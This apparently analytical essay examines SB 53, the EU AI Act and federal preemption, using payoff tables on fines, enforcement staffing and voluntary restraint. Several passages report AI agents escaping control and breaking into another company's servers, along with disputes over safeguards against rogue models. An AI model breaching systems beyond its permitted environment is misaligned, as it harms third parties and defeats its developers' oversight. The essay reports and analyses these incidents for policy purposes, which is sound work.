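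When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Under the law's narrower definition, losing control of a model is a reportable incident only if someone dies or is injured. A model that deceives its developer counts only if the deception materially increases the risk of catastrophe.

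SB 53 also protects safety staff who report a serious danger or a violation to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It does not extend this protection to reports made to outside evaluators such as METR. The law therefore might not have protected the three researchers OpenAI fired in October if the company objected to what they told METR, though other employment laws might have.

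### What the European Union requires

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Developers must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also address risks such as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026). Unlike SB 53, the Act requires them to reduce these risks regardless of what they have promised.

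Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Developers of the most advanced models who sign its safety chapter agree to adopt a safety framework, evaluate their models and report serious incidents. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

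After Meta refused to sign the code, Anthropic and Google both announced that they would. The Act binds Meta too, so Meta still had to show its compliance some other way. Signing was worthwhile for the legal certainty whatever Meta did, so this isn't really a case of a practice surviving a rival's defection.

The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段* (高, 2026), it can demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and require a developer to withdraw a model. The largest fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Amendments have postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, which are separate from the duties on frontier models, to December 2027 and August 2028.

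The office first used its powers on 24 August, when it sent model developers formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests covered security and copyright (Euractiv, *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). In October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about cyberattacks by AI systems that had escaped control.

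*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. One reason for doubt is that the Act mainly covers models on the European market, and OpenAI was still testing the models that broke into Hugging Face.

### Attempts to override the states

SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. The Pentagon might therefore be able to exempt a supplier from part of the law by writing a conflicting term into their contract.

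In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase such laws, and has opposed every federal attempt to do so since the order.

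Congress has clearer authority to override state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June that would do so for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a Senate draft from September that would also override state AI laws, but would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. In November, Amodei was still asking for a federal law.

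The two drafts would affect restraint very differently. If Congress overrode SB 53 and put little in its place, it would remove a weak duty and leave developers with the payoffs they had before. The Senate's version could impose a much stronger duty than any state has. Even an unsuccessful bill could discourage developers from investing in compliance, because they may expect the state law to disappear.

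New York and Illinois have followed California in passing similar laws. In September, California added a scheme for independent verification of AI systems. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) lists it as the third state with such a law, after Connecticut and Virginia. The scheme is voluntary, according to the California State Senate.

### Whether the fines are large enough

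A rough calculation shows how much the two laws differ. Suppose a developer has annual revenue of $14 billion, the figure Axios gave for Anthropic in February 2026, and can release a model a month early by skipping safety work that the law requires. Assume, using invented figures, that the early release adds 10% to one month's revenue, that half of the extra revenue is profit, and that the regulator has a 20% chance of detecting the breach and imposing the largest fine. The early release then adds about $58 million in profit.

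| Law | Largest fine | Expected fine at 20% | Chance of detection that would cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | $0.2 million | None is high enough |
| SB 53 before the cut, one violation | $10 million | $2 million | None is high enough |
| EU AI Act | $420 million | $84 million | 14% |

At a 20% chance of detection, the fine would have to be about $292 million to cancel the gain. California could fine the company for several violations at once, but even if detection were certain, it would take about 58 violations to cancel the gain. The cap is also too low for smaller developers. On the same assumptions, a company with revenue of $500 million, the minimum for the framework duty, would gain about $2.1 million.

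The European fine grows in proportion to the company's size, so the 14% figure is the same for any company whose fine would exceed the €15 million minimum. The figure is much more sensitive to the value of a month's lead. If early release added 50% to the month's revenue, the chance of detection would have to be 69%. Regulators rarely impose the maximum fine, and a tenth of it would be $42 million, less than even the original gain.

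Europe's power to restrict a model may be a stronger deterrent than the fine. If Europe provided a fifth of the developer's revenue, losing that revenue for a month would reduce profit by about $117 million, twice the gain from releasing early.

Besides leading to fines, a proven violation could help customers or investors win lawsuits, and it would embarrass a company that markets itself as careful. State attorneys general can also put pressure on developers without using SB 53. In August, a group of them criticised OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident for failing to confirm that its test environment was isolated, in a letter issued by the Iowa Attorney General (2026).

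### A duty on everyone

A duty to take a particular precaution, backed by a large enough penalty, directly changes each developer's payoff. In the starting case of the six-developer example, a penalty of 10 on every violator would raise the payoff gap from −4 to +6, however many others comply. Like a flat reward for restraint, the penalty would work without compliance first reaching a tipping point.

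This assumes that the regulator can pursue every violator. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when its powers took effect. Suppose a regulator has the staff to pursue only two developers at a time. A lone violator is sure to be penalized, but if all six developers break the rule, each has only a one in three chance of being penalized.

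| Number of others complying (k) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator can pursue every violator | +6 | +6 | +6 | +6 | +6 | +6 |
| Regulator can pursue two | −0.7 | 0 | +1 | +2.7 | +6 | +6 |

The understaffed regulator turns the dilemma into a coordination game. If nobody complies, the regulator can't pursue every developer, so each may escape enforcement. Once two of the six comply, the regulator has fewer violators to pursue, and the other four do better by complying too. A few developers that obey the law early would therefore make it easier to enforce against the rest, as would hiring more inspectors.

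Tips can also make up for a small staff. The Commission has opened channels for complaints from the public, companies that build on a developer's models, and whistleblowers. It may need them to learn of incidents. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face incident from a company's blog post.

### A duty to keep one's promises

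California's SB 53 mostly works by penalising developers that break their own frameworks. This makes their promises more credible, but it also gives them a reason to promise less.

Suppose a strong safety promise earns a company goodwill worth 2, but there is a 30% chance that the company will later lose 10 by keeping it. Without a law, the company would break the promise in that case and lose only 1 in embarrassment, so the promise is worth 1.7 to it. If a law added a penalty of 12 for breaking the promise, the company would keep it. But the promise would then be worth −1, and a company that foresaw this would not make it. If the company may instead revise the promise and suffer only the embarrassment, the promise is worth 1.7 again but restrains the company no more than it would without the law.

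SB 53 is closest to the last case. A developer may change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Read literally, this might let a developer change its framework, release a model and explain the change up to a month later, though a court might hold that the old version applied until the new one was published.

Under the law, quietly breaking a promise is still riskier than openly withdrawing it, as Mowshowitz wanted Anthropic to do. After an open withdrawal, rivals at least know what they are facing. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

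#### Whether companies promised less

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. It did not list the law among the three problems it said had made the old policy unworkable, though the timing suggests a link. In December 2025 it had already reduced its legal exposure by publishing a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and keeping the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy that could go further than the law required. Breaking the pledge to pause might therefore not have violated SB 53.

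If a company has one document for the regulator and another for the public, it can keep making ambitious promises, but the law may not protect the most important ones.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation under SB 53 after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. OpenAI had rated the model as a high cybersecurity risk. The group said OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards against such a model going rogue, and that the company had not applied them. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

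OpenAI admitted that its wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure such independence. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thought the wording was clear. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and there has been no public ruling. If OpenAI's defence succeeds, developers will have good reason to use vague wording.

Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. A company only has to adopt a plan of its choice, follow it or change it, and be honest about it.

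Some frameworks have become more demanding. OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules in August, but because of the July break-in, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic added Risk Reports to its policy when it removed the pause. It is hard to credit or blame the law for any of these changes because there are so few companies and they face so many other pressures.

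### Whether companies that are bound want rivals bound

A company that already restrains itself has less to lose from a law that requires restraint. If this made each new adopter a supporter of regulation, voluntary restraint by some companies could lead to a law that binds the whole industry, even when market forces alone could not make the others follow.

The six-developer example supports only part of this idea. Suppose a law made all six restrain, giving each a payoff of 16. The next table shows how much the law would add to a developer's payoff, depending on how many already restrain voluntarily.

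| Number already restraining | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain to a company that restrains | – | +10 | +8 | +6 | +4 | +2 |
| Gain to a company that does not | +6 | +4 | +2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

Voluntary restraint creates committed supporters of regulation, but it can also create opponents. When a company starts to restrain itself, its own gain from the law rises by 4 because it has already accepted the burden. Every other company's gain falls by 2 because it now gets some of the benefit without the law. If no company restrains itself, all six would gain from the law. Once four do, the other two would lose from it and have a reason to lobby against it.

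OpenAI's support for SB 53 seems to have grown after the law bound it. The company opposed the bill, but in August 2026 it became the first major developer to ask California to strengthen the law. It wanted SB 53 to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor those models for serious incidents, such as breaching another company's security and exposing confidential data.

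The July break-in explains this at least as well. OpenAI was already tightening its own rules and had disclosed the incident voluntarily, so a law requiring the same of its rivals would have added little to its burden. Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar incidents, which may have made it easier to argue that the problem was not limited to OpenAI.

OpenAI's support had limits. At the end of September, executives of leading AI companies met President Trump and endorsed the self-regulatory federal approach behind the voluntary White House accord. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that opposes a patchwork of state AI laws. These positions are consistent if OpenAI wants a single national rule, but they also let it support a modest state law while its president helps fund a campaign against stronger ones.

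Anthropic has supported regulation more consistently. It endorsed SB 53 before the bill passed, and in February 2026 it gave $20 million to a political group that favours AI safeguards. In June it published a framework for federal legislation (Anthropic, 2026), which it also meant as a guide for states and other countries. The framework calls for binding audits of frontier models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. In an essay published with the framework, Amodei promised substantial funding for the company's policy work. Anthropic acknowledged that it was more confident in some parts of the framework than others.

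The proposal is consistent with the table, since Anthropic had already accepted much of the burden it wanted to impose on others. But Anthropic wanted regulation before any applied to it, so its case is not evidence that being regulated changed its position.

#### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics' explanation is regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that are supposed to control them, for instance to burden their competitors. David Sacks accused Anthropic of pursuing it in October 2025, almost a year before he made the same charge about the call to slow down.

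A large developer might welcome a fixed expense such as an annual audit, even if the audit made nobody safer, because the expense burdens small developers more.

SB 53 is a poor example of regulatory capture, because it exempts developers below the $500 million threshold from its framework duty and requires only a simpler report from them. Its heaviest duties fall on the companies accused of wanting it. The industry also lobbied to weaken it. Capture is a greater danger in the details of later rules, such as who qualifies as an auditor or which tests a model must pass, because the leading companies know the most about these and could favour methods they already use.

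Governments, companies and research groups draw on the same small pool of experts. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, lists a writer who has since joined Anthropic, an adviser now at OpenAI, and another writer now at the state office that receives incident reports. A regulator with few independent experts may find it hard to reject what the companies tell it. These job changes are not evidence of wrongdoing, however, and California needs people who understand the technology.

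Amodei's later proposal for legal speed limits is harder to judge. A limit would slow whichever company was moving fastest, which could be Anthropic, but it could also protect a leader by making it harder for others to catch up. A better test of Anthropic's motives would be whether it supported a limit that applied to the leading developer first and let its competitors keep moving.
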